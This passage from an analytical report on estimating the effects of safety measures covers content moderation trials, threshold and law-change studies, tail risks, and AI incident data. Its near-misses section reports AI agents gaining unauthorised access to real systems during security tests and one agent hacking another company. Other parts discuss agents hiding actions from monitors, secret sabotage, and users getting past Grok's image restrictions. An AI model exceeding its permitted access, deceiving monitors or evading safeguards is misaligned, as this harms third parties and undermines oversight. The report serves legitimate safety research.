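Even if the average effect is right, it covers only the people who read the posts. The posts stayed up for everyone else, so the trial does not estimate what happens to the targets of abuse when a platform removes it for all users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting readers decide whether to open them. They do not conclude that moderation is harmful overall.

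### Trials of chatbots on recruited users

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a larger trial with ChatGPT. The team included OpenAI researchers, but the participants were recruits who used the chatbot as instructed. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine arms, which combined three interfaces (text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal and non-personal).

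Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less with other people. Participants in every arm used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused them.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This is the finding most relevant to safety, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people used the chatbot. They adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but that can't account for events during the month, such as a breakup in the second week that makes someone lonelier and leads them to talk to ChatGPT more.

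A similar problem weakens the comparisons between arms. After adjusting for daily use, Fang and colleagues found that people with either voice interface were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the interface affected use, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Someone who types for ten minutes a day is probably more unusual than someone who speaks for ten. Comparing people with equal use therefore compares different kinds of people, which partly undoes the benefit of randomisation.

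Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included a control group without AI. They asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships.

How reassuring that is depends on what the trial could have detected. With n people in each of two arms, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is

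2.80 × √(2/n)

With 183 people split equally, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is 0.41 standard deviations. If the researchers adjust for starting scores that correlate at 0.8 with final ones, this falls to 0.25. The trial would probably have missed an effect as large as the toxicity filter's. It is reasonable evidence that three weeks of Replika do not greatly change the average person's social life, but it can't rule out a moderate effect, or a large one on a few people.

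Guingrich and Graziano found that participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. Both measures are self-reported and neither was randomised, so people who expect a lot from a companion may give higher ratings on both.

Safety interventions themselves have had fewer outside trials. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that sends each exchange with a chatbot to a second AI model, by default from a different company. The second model checks for fourteen kinds of problem, including flattery, overconfidence and invented facts. If it finds one, a small label appears under the reply, which the user can click for an explanation. The tool never blocks or changes anything.

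In a two-week study of 45 frequent chatbot users, nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks of AI, but this did not necessarily lead to a discernible change in behaviour. Awareness is easier to change than behaviour, especially among people who have just spent two weeks using a tool designed to raise it. The lack of visible change in behaviour is also weak evidence, because even if the researchers compared each person with their own earlier behaviour, a study of 45 people would have 80% power only for average changes of about 0.42 standard deviations or more.

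Recruited trials suit common outcomes such as mood or loneliness better than rare ones such as suicide attempts. At the rate used in the crisis feature example, about 0.3 attempts would be expected among 981 people followed for 28 days. People in acute danger may also be less likely to volunteer for daily tasks and surveys, so a larger trial might still include too few of the users who matter most.

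### Cases on either side of a threshold

Many safeguards act when a classifier's score passes a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.90, a message that scores 0.901 triggers the safeguard and one that scores 0.899 does not, although the two are almost identical. A regression discontinuity design relies on this similarity. Researchers plot later outcomes against the score and measure any jump at the threshold.

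In practice, some cases above the line escape and some below it don't. On Facebook, a user's report can lead to the deletion of a low-scoring comment, and another system may exempt a high-scoring one. The design is then called fuzzy, and the effect is

jump in the average outcome / jump in the share of cases treated

Suppose crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 80%, and the average number of later violations drops from 0.23 to 0.16. The effect of deletion is then −0.07 / 0.6, or about −0.12 violations. This effect applies only to comments whose deletion depended on which side of the threshold they fell.

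*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied this design to 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if it scored above one threshold, and deleted it and warned its author if it scored above a higher one. The researchers took the first comment by each user, or in each thread, that scored within 0.05 of a threshold, and counted what happened next.

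| Effect of deleting a comment | Average just below the threshold | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's later violations, over 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Author's later posts and comments, over 7 days | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |
| Later violations in the same thread | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| Later comments in the same thread | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |

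The author rows cover people with no recent violations, and the thread rows cover threads with 20 or fewer comments before the deletion. In longer threads, deletion had no clear effect. A violation here means a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

These effects are large, and in short threads they extend beyond the original author. Deletion prevented an estimated 0.88 violations by other people. Part of that drop came from conversations ending sooner, but violations fell by more than comments did (63% versus 48%), so the remaining conversation was probably milder too.

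Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe the effect on authors as lasting, while the effect on how much they posted faded. Their figures suggest that the deterrent effect faded too, with most of the benefit coming early. Each outcome counts everything since the deletion, so if the first week's reduction had continued, it would have reached about 0.47 violations by day 28, but the estimate was 0.19 (interval 0.09 to 0.29).

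The design assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold and that people can't place themselves just below it. The second assumption is more plausible for Facebook comments, because users rarely know a comment's score, than for chatbot requests. Someone seeking weapons advice from a chatbot can reword a request until it passes, so the requests just below the threshold may come from unusually persistent people. Researchers can check for this by looking for a pile-up of cases just below the threshold, or for a jump in users' earlier behavior at the threshold.

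The outcome measure also has a weakness, because Facebook's own moderation systems decided which later comments counted as violations. A user who learned to phrase threats more cautiously would appear to have improved.

Most importantly, a threshold study measures effects only for cases near the threshold. The most explicit threats score far above it, and deleting them may do more or less good than deleting borderline ones. Comments just below the deletion threshold were already hidden, so the table compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving a comment alone. At the lower threshold, hiding had no significant effect on later behaviour. Hiding may still have protected readers who would otherwise have seen the comment, but this study didn't measure that.

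A chatbot company could run the same analysis on its crisis classifier using existing logs, without withholding the feature from anyone. The analysis would show how borderline users respond to a helpline message, but little about users who state a plan. The sample would also be small. In the earlier example, 50,000 of ten million users trigger the classifier. If a tenth of them scored just above the threshold, the study would have 5,000 people on that side. A randomised trial would need about 17,600 flagged users per arm to detect a fall in attempts from 2% to 1.6%, and a threshold study would need even more people because it must also estimate how risk rises with the score.

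### Places that a law affected more than others

When a new rule affects some people or places more than others, researchers can compare how much each group changed. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(after − before, where exposure is high) − (after − before, where exposure is low)

The subtraction removes stable differences between the groups and any trend they share. The remainder is the rule's effect only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule. Whether trends are parallel depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose attacks fall from 20 to 14 in highly exposed towns and from 10 to 8 elsewhere. The rule prevented 4 attacks if, without it, attacks would have fallen by the same number in both groups, but only 2 if they would have fallen by the same percentage.

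*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) uses this design to study the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), a German law on hate speech. The act became law in October 2017. From January 2018, large social media companies could be fined up to €50 million if they failed to promptly remove hateful posts that users had reported.

The researchers first checked whether the law changed what people could read. The toxicity of tweets about refugees fell by about 5% among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), compared with other users. Twitter's archive contained only surviving tweets, so this figure combines the effects of Twitter removing posts and people deciding not to write them, both of which reduce readers' exposure.

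They then looked at attacks on refugees, using 10,080 incidents that two German organisations recorded between 2016 and 2019. For each of about 4,500 municipalities, they estimated how many residents followed the AfD on Facebook, as a proxy for exposure to anti-refugee content there. After the law, municipalities with one standard deviation more followers per head had 1% fewer incidents relative to the others. This is one of very few studies of online moderation that measure physical harm as the outcome.

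The 1% figure is hard to interpret because incidents were rare. The researchers transformed the counts with a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers, so that they could read changes as percentages, but the average municipality had only about 0.14 incidents a quarter. The function falls by 0.88 when a place goes from one incident to none, so the coefficient of −0.009 means roughly 0.01 fewer incidents a quarter, or about 7% of the average. The finding also held for plain counts, so its direction is fairly secure, but its size depends heavily on the scale used to measure it.

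The drop in attacks is hard to explain without an online cause. After the law took effect, attacks fell where the AfD had many Facebook followers but rose, in relative terms, where it had many voters. Any other explanation, such as the federal election held just before the law took effect, would have to account for both changes. The flow of refugees into Germany had already slowed sharply in March 2016, more than a year before the law. Until the law, incidents followed similar trends in municipalities with many and few AfD followers, which supports the assumption of parallel trends without proving that they would have continued.

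The evidence on how the law worked is weaker. The estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and Jiménez Durán and colleagues infer that moderation made attacks harder to organise. But they knew the number of attackers in only 9% of incidents. Group attacks were also more common among those incidents before the law, so an equal percentage fall in both types would have produced a larger estimate for group attacks. Surveys showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees.

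Comparing municipalities doesn't measure the law's national effect, because any fall they all shared cancels out. To estimate that effect, the researchers built a synthetic control, an average of 21 other countries weighted to match Germany's hate crime rate before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than this average. But because only one country was treated, other events in Germany during that period could account for some of the gap.

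The German result is compatible with the trial in which filtering made readers more anxious, because the law may have protected refugees, while the trial measured effects on the people reading the posts. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, suggest that language models could soften hateful posts instead of removing them. That might preserve more of the contact between friends, but testing it would require a trial that measures harm to both readers and targets.

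Researchers can make similar comparisons for AI products when a rule covers only some users. Character.AI, for example, ended open-ended chat for under-18s, so researchers could compare hospital visits for self-harm among 16- and 17-year-olds with those among 18- and 19-year-olds, before and after the change. Any effect would be diluted, however, because the younger group includes teenagers who never used the service. If 5% of the younger group had used the service and the change prevented a fifth of cases among them, the group's total would fall by only about 1%. A randomised comparison would need more than 300,000 cases to detect a fall that small, and a difference-in-differences study would need more still.

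### Grok and the missing time series

Sometimes a change reaches everyone at once and leaves no less-exposed group. Researchers can then use an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before the change and compares it with what followed. If the change comes at time T, a simple version is

Y_t = a + b × t + c × D_t + d × (t − T) × D_t

where D_t is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The sudden shift is c, and d is the change in slope. The method improves on comparing two averages because it allows for an existing trend, but it assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time.

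A restriction on Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, looks like a good case for this method. After X introduced one-click image editing, many users asked Grok to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated from a sample that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. In January 2026, xAI announced technical restrictions.

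The published figures aren't enough to estimate the effect of the restrictions. They give a single total of 3 million images over 11 days, or about 270,000 a day, but no daily counts from before the restrictions and no count made the same way afterwards. A later total would still be hard to interpret, because the 11 days followed the launch of a new feature. If use had been falling by 5% a day as the novelty wore off, it would have dropped by almost four-fifths within a month without any restrictions.

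Later reports show that the restrictions were incomplete. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June. According to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), users got past the restrictions with veiled descriptions, and Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence that the new measures worked. Nobody knows how many images WIRED's search would have found in January, so its count is consistent with a fall of 10% or of 99%.

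To produce a usable series, someone would have to sample Grok's public images every day, from weeks before the restriction to weeks after it, and label them all with the same classifier. They would also need counts from other image tools, since some users will have switched to them. Outsiders can rarely start in time, because they learn of a restriction when the company announces it. If they routinely sampled several products, they would already have a baseline by then.

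### How observational estimates fared against an experiment

Natural experiments rest on assumptions that researchers can support but not prove. Data from Pandora, an internet radio service, allow a rare check on this kind of reasoning. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, describe a 21-month experiment that gave nearly 35 million listeners different numbers of advertisements. They then tried to recover the experiment's results by applying standard observational methods to only the 18 million listeners who had received the normal number.

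| Method | Change in hours listened for each extra ad per hour | Change in days active |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| The same, adjusted for past listening, age and postcode | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Differences in advertisers' demand between groups | −11.5% | −8.9% |

The simple comparison overstates how much ads reduce listening hours, partly because of confounding. Advertisers limit how often one person hears the same ad, so Pandora runs out of suitable ads for heavy listeners and plays them fewer per hour.

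Adjusting for more information made the estimates worse. Goli and colleagues suggest that the adjustments also removed some of the variation in advertising that did not bias the estimates, so a larger share of the remaining variation did. Without the experiment, an analyst could not have known that the adjusted estimates were worse and would probably have trusted them more.

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on natural experiments. Advertisers want to reach some age groups in some cities more than others, so similar listeners receive different numbers of ads for reasons that seem unrelated to their habits. Economists call this kind of variation an instrument. This instrument predicted the number of ads very strongly and passed the usual test of strength, but it gave the largest error, presumably because people of the same age in different cities also listen differently.

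For subscriptions, observational methods got even the direction of the effect wrong. They suggested that more ads led fewer people to pay for the ad-free service, but in the experiment more ads led more people to pay. A company that made the same mistake about a safety feature could remove one that protects people.

The Pandora comparison covered only one company and didn't include a threshold design, which has the advantage that the company's own rule decides who gets treated. But its result isn't isolated. *Close Enough?* tested observational methods on hundreds of advertising experiments at Facebook, and Goli and colleagues cite this line of work as showing that such methods often produce substantially different estimates from experiments. Sigerson and colleagues summarise a workshop in which platform experts also expected confounding in their companies' observational data.

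Companies could test how far to trust these methods for safety. A company that has run even one good holdout could ask an outside team to estimate the same effect from the remaining logs, without seeing the holdout's result. A close match would make the method more credible for similar features that nobody can ethically withhold.

### Who may see the data

Most of this work depends on a company's consent. One of the three researchers in the Facebook threshold study worked at Meta. Goli and colleagues disclose that Pandora let them publish on condition that they did not discuss what the results implied for its policies. The browser extensions needed no permission, but they recorded only what appeared on participants' screens, not classifier scores or what happened to other users.

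Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning that they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks or how well a company's measures against them work, so studies of a safeguard's effect qualify. National regulators must approve each request, and a company can ask them to change a request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

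Article 40 covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates it or if it is part of a designated service, as Grok is on X. Researchers can't use the article to make a company run an experiment. They can ask for the results of past tests, or for the scores, thresholds and dates that a natural experiment requires, but only if the company kept those records.

The same Act requires designated services to assess their risks, take effective measures against them and pay for a yearly independent audit. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. None of these laws explicitly requires an estimate of how much harm a safeguard prevents. A developer can supply test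 scores, descriptions of its procedures and lists of incidents without comparing users who had the safeguard with users who didn't.

The German law shows the difference between reporting activity and measuring an effect. It required platforms to publish reports twice a year. Jiménez Durán and colleagues learned from these that Twitter had received almost 500,000 complaints in 2018 and removed at least 50,000 tweets. But to find out whether the law had made anyone safer, they needed records of attacks. About three-quarters of those records came from police data released in answer to questions in parliament.

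California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, comes closest to the crisis feature. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Like counts of banned accounts, that number can rise without any reduction in harm. If operators also had to record the score that triggered each referral, the threshold in force that day, and the cases that scored just below it, researchers could at least compare what users just above and just below the threshold did next.

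## Tail harms that average effects do not show

A company that logs every score, threshold and date can still miss most of the harm if it reports only an average effect. A small group of users may bear nearly all of the harm, or a few very large events may cause most of the loss. The worst event may also not have happened yet, so the data would not include it.

### Harm that falls on a few users

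Some of the best data on concentrated exposure come from the 2020 US election. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much content active adult American users saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. A source met that definition once Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it publishing misinformation twice, according to an article by misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, republished by the University of Technology Sydney.

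Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. But 23% of users, about 53 million accounts, received nearly 80% of the content from these sources, on average about thirteen times as much per account as other users. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, these sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content seen from pages and groups. Covert influence operations can have an even narrower audience. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* found that 1% of users accounted for 55% of views of the networks' content on Facebook and 96% on Instagram.

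Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also ran an experiment with nearly 16,000 consenting users. For three months around the election, they removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half the users, which cut exposure in those feeds by about 70%. They tracked ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims, polarisation and trust in the media. None changed measurably, even among the heaviest consumers.

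The finding for the heaviest consumers is much less certain than the finding for the average user. A trial with about 8,000 people per arm has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.044 standard deviations. If the participants resembled all users, the most exposed 2.5% numbered only about 200 per arm, and the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect among them was 0.28 standard deviations. If only those people were affected, an effect of that size would have moved the overall average by 0.007 standard deviations, which is far too little for the trial to detect.

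Rizoiu adds that the treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day. Meta's 63 emergency election measures also meant that the control group's feed had less misinformation than usual. Any source the fact-checkers hadn't flagged counted as trustworthy. For COVID vaccines, researchers have estimated that unflagged misleading material had 46 times the total impact of the material fact-checkers flagged. The experiment is good evidence that removing flagged sources for three months barely changes the average volunteer's attitudes, but it can't rule out a large effect on a few people.

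Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee, made a similar complaint about the company's published averages. TIME quotes her telling British lawmakers that users at the 95th percentile of exposure have a radically different experience from the median user, and that the 99th percentile is more extreme still. She argued that the people who commit violence come from this hyper-exposed group. Even if they do, exposure may not be the cause, because people drawn to violence also look for violent content. Facebook's research found that users with strong digital skills sometimes used them to seek out more hate speech. To learn whether a protection helps the people Haugen worried about, researchers have to measure its effect on the most exposed users. Facebook's 2019 study of bad experiences couldn't do that, because it counted seeing one bad post the same as seeing two hundred.

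### Quantile and subgroup effects

Researchers can compare the most exposed users by estimating a quantile effect, the difference between the two arms at a chosen point in the distribution of outcomes:

Q₁(q) − Q₀(q)

Q₁(q) is the level that a share q of the treatment arm falls below, and Q₀(q) is the corresponding level for the control arm. Setting q = 0.5 compares the two arms' medians, and setting q = 0.99 compares their 99th percentiles.

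Suppose that without a filter, 90% of users see 2 harmful posts a day, 9% see 20 and 1% see 400, for an average of 7.6. A filter removes all the harmful posts for the 90%, half for the 9% and none for the 1%. The average falls by 36%, to 4.9, and the share of users who see any harmful post falls from 100% to 10%. The 99.5th percentile stays at 400, so the quantile effect there is zero.

A quantile effect compares two distributions, though, and the people at a given percentile may differ between arms. If a filter protected everyone who would have seen 400 posts but caused another 1% of users to see 400, the 99.5th percentile would again stay the same, even though the filter greatly helped some users and hurt others. Extreme quantiles are also noisy, because with 10,000 users per arm, only about ten in each lie above the 99.9th percentile. And quantiles are no use for a rare yes-or-no outcome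 such as a suicide attempt, because the percentiles are zero up to the 99th and beyond.

A subgroup effect makes it clear who is being compared, because researchers sort people by their exposure before the experiment and then compare the arms within, say, the top 1%. They have to choose the groups in advance to avoid picking out a chance result. A company with ten million users would have 100,000 people in its top 1%, enough to detect an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations on a common outcome. For rare outcomes, the number of cases again limits what the experiment can detect. Sorting by past exposure also misses people whose crisis begins after the experiment starts, such as a user who has just lost a job.

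### When a few events cause most of the loss

A company can find its most exposed users in its logs, but when a few events account for most of the loss, the data usually don't include the most harmful ones.

Suppose that every incident costs at least $1,000 and that the chance of a larger loss follows a Pareto distribution:

P(loss > x) = (1,000 / x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1.2, a loss ten times as large is about sixteen times as rare. The average loss is then α/(α − 1) times the minimum, or $6,000, but the variance is infinite, as it is for any α of 2 or less. The variance measured in a sample therefore does not converge as the sample grows, because each new record loss pushes it up.

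The costliest fraction f of incidents accounts for a share f^(1 − 1/α) of the expected loss.

| Exponent α | Share of expected loss from the largest 1% of incidents | Share from the largest 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 43% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.2% |

Suppose an analyst collects 1,000 incidents from the distribution with α = 1.2. In 37% of such samples, no loss exceeds $316,000, the level that one incident in a thousand exceeds. In those samples, the average is typically about $4,100, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about $3,400 to $4,800, well below the true average of $6,000. The missing large losses lower both the average and the measured spread, so the interval is too low and too narrow. With ordinary data, an analyst can halve the typical error by collecting four times as many observations, but here it takes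 64 times as many.

This can mislead a company that ranks interventions by how many incidents they prevent. With the same exponent, an intervention that stops half of the costliest 1% of incidents prevents only 1 incident in 200 but 23% of the expected loss. One that stops 40% of the smaller incidents prevents about 21% of the loss. Analysts often cap extreme values to reduce noise in an experiment, which makes the problem worse. If they capped losses at the 99th percentile, about $46,000, the intervention against the costliest incidents would seem to prevent only 6% of the loss.

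The value 1.2 is illustrative, and records of AI incidents are too incomplete to establish the real exponent, α. Even with a complete record of 1,000 incidents, an analyst who estimated α from the 100 largest and got 1.2 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.96 to 1.44. At the top of that range, the largest 1% of incidents cause about a quarter of the expected loss. If α is 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite. Real losses are limited by the number of people and the amount of property that exist, but that limit is little help to an analyst whose recorded losses are all far below it.

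### What a quiet year is evidence for

Sometimes the sample contains no serious event at all. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of producing one, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that the data do not reject at the usual standard:

p ≈ 3 / n

A company with 100 million users and no catastrophe in a year could therefore put the annual risk below 3 in 100 million per user. Across all its users, that still allows three catastrophes a year. Having more users doesn't lower this total, because the company has still observed the whole population for only one year. To bring the limit down to one catastrophe a century, it would need 300 years without a catastrophe at constant risk. Developers replace their models every few months, so the risk changes within a year.

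A year without a catastrophe is also very weak evidence that a safeguard works. Suppose catastrophes would occur once every ten years on average if the safeguard were useless, and once every hundred years if it removed 90% of the risk. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 90% in the first case and 99% in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should raise the probability that the safeguard works from 50% to about 52%. Ten years without a catastrophe would raise it to 71%.

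Randomisation can't solve this, and not only because the event is rare. Suppose that a company gives its biology classifier to half its accounts, and someone in the other half uses the model to start a pandemic. The pandemic infects users in both arms. If C(z) is the harm that the catastrophe does to each person when the company assigns the classifier according to the list z, the difference between the arms is

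C(z) − C(z) = 0

A holdout would show the same difference between arms for a perfect classifier and a useless one, because an attack would harm people in both arms. This is the extreme case of interference, in which the whole world forms a single cluster. Researchers could instead record which arm the attacker's account was in, if they could trace the account. But when the arms are equal in size, the attacker would be in the control arm half the time even if the classifier were useless. A single attack from that arm would therefore only double the odds that the classifier was perfect rather than useless, which is far too little evidence to justify the harm.

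### Forecasting the worst queries

Developers can learn something about rare failures without waiting for them, because they can send a model the same query many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses repeated sampling to forecast failures at a scale far beyond what it tests. For each query, it measures the share of replies that show the unwanted behaviour, called the elicitation probability. If a model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, and a single test would almost certainly miss the failure.

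Small chances add up over many queries, as they do over an attacker's repeated attempts. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a bad reply, a million queries have a 63% chance of getting at least one. A deployment can therefore be risky even if no single query reliably gets a bad reply.

Much of the risk usually comes from the most dangerous queries, and a small test set probably doesn't include them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the worst queries they do have. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

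ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest observations in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls almost linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

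Suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000,000 for the worst query in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast probability is then about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

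Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on automatically generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a safety decision. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten.

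The average error is less encouraging, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most forecasts were useful, but a developer couldn't tell in advance which ones would be badly wrong. The method did better in a test of whether different standing instructions lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Its predicted probability missed the true one by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

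The forecasts assume that queries after launch come from the same distribution as the test queries, but real attackers adapt to the model and share what works. The largest deployments Jones and colleagues simulated had 500,000 queries, while popular models process billions a day. Most of the misuse tests also used a stand-in for the behaviour, such as the probability of one specific sentence about how to make a gas.

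Within those limits, a developer could use the method to compare a model with and without a safeguard on the same queries. The comparison would show whether the safeguard stops common attacks but not the most effective ones, which an average refusal rate would hide. It would still measure the safeguard's effect on the model's replies, not on catastrophes.

### Near misses from AI agents

Aviation and other industries study near misses because they are far more common than disasters. AI developers began publishing many of their own near misses in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In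 separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) allowed internet access on purpose. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of those tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

OpenAI announced in August that it would slow the development of its models after an agent under test hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Last Week in AI (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed nine misalignment incidents. Fortune reported that the total had reached 19 by mid-October and that most of the cases dated from May or June. The rise from 9 to 19 therefore reflects more disclosure and is not evidence that agents misbehaved more often in the autumn.

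Near misses can be numerous enough for a trial to measure. A randomised comparison needs only about 71 of them to detect a safeguard that halves their number. But the count depends on how thoroughly the company searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth among transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which an initial filter passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

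The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small test. A method that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch all four 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the wider search, so they may have been easier to find than unknown ones. And a model that hid its actions well might leave nothing for Claude to recognise, so the near misses that are found may be a poor sample of the ones that matter most.

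### Whether small incidents share causes with large ones

A fall in near misses predicts a fall in catastrophes only to the extent that they have the same causes. Suppose that one cause produces all near misses and half of the risk of catastrophe. If a safeguard prevents 80% of both the near misses and the catastrophes due to that cause, near misses fall by 80% but the total risk of catastrophe falls by only 40%. If the cause plays no part in catastrophes, the risk doesn't fall, and it could rise if the company relaxes its other precautions because it sees fewer incidents.

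*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the published incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The UK AISI incident suggests that fixing the misconfigured internet connection would not have been enough, because the model misbehaved there with internet access that its testers had deliberately provided.

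Another innocent explanation is that the model thought its targets were simulated. If so, it might behave well when it knew the stakes were real, and the incidents would be weak evidence about catastrophes. UK AISI tested this by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model, when asked separately, often judged that such an attack would be harmful. This is fairly good evidence that the incidents came from a tendency that could also cause larger harm, at least in this model and this scenario. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers could show that the model believed them.

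Different routes to catastrophe have different causes. A model that secretly sabotages safety research for months has to conceal its aims, while a model that breaks into a server to finish its task may not try to hide. METR's June 2026 progress report plots agent incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how deceptive it was, which separates the two cases. If a safeguard cut reckless incidents by 80% and left deceptive ones unchanged, the total incident count would fall sharply while the risk of sabotage stayed the same. Agent incidents also provide almost no evidence about people who deliberately use a chatbot to make a weapon.

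A company with enough incidents could check the assumption directly by grading each incident by severity and comparing the safeguard's effect at each grade. If the safeguard cut trivial incidents by 80%, moderate ones by 50% and serious ones by 20%, there would be no reason to expect it to prevent 80% of catastrophes. An equal percentage reduction at every observed grade would be more encouraging, although the company would still have no catastrophic cases to check.

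### Fault trees and safety cases

Engineers who can't observe a disaster often break it into steps they can test. A fault tree shows which combinations of failures would lead to the disaster. If several failures must all happen, the engineers multiply their probabilities. If any one failure is enough, they add the probabilities, which is roughly right when the probabilities are small.

For an AI agent, a simple tree might require that the agent attempts a destructive action, that an automated monitor misses it, and that a human reviewer misses it too. If the agent attempts one in 1% of runs, and the monitor and the reviewer each miss 10% of attempts, the chance of damage is 1 in 10,000 runs:

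0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

A developer can estimate each of these numbers with ordinary tests, such as the planted commands Anthropic used to test its auto mode. But measuring the final probability directly would require tens of thousands of runs.

The multiplication assumes that the two checks fail independently. Suppose that 5% of attempts look so ordinary that both the monitor and the reviewer miss them. Each check can still have a 10% miss rate, but both now fail together about 5.3% of the time instead of 1%, so the risk is five times as high. The estimated benefit of improving a check changes even more. If the developer halves the monitor's miss rate to 5%, the risk would fall by half if the failures were independent. But if the remaining 5% are the attempts that both checks miss, joint failures fall only from 5.3% to 5%. To find out which calculation applies, testers have to run the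 same attempts past both checks and record how often they fail together.

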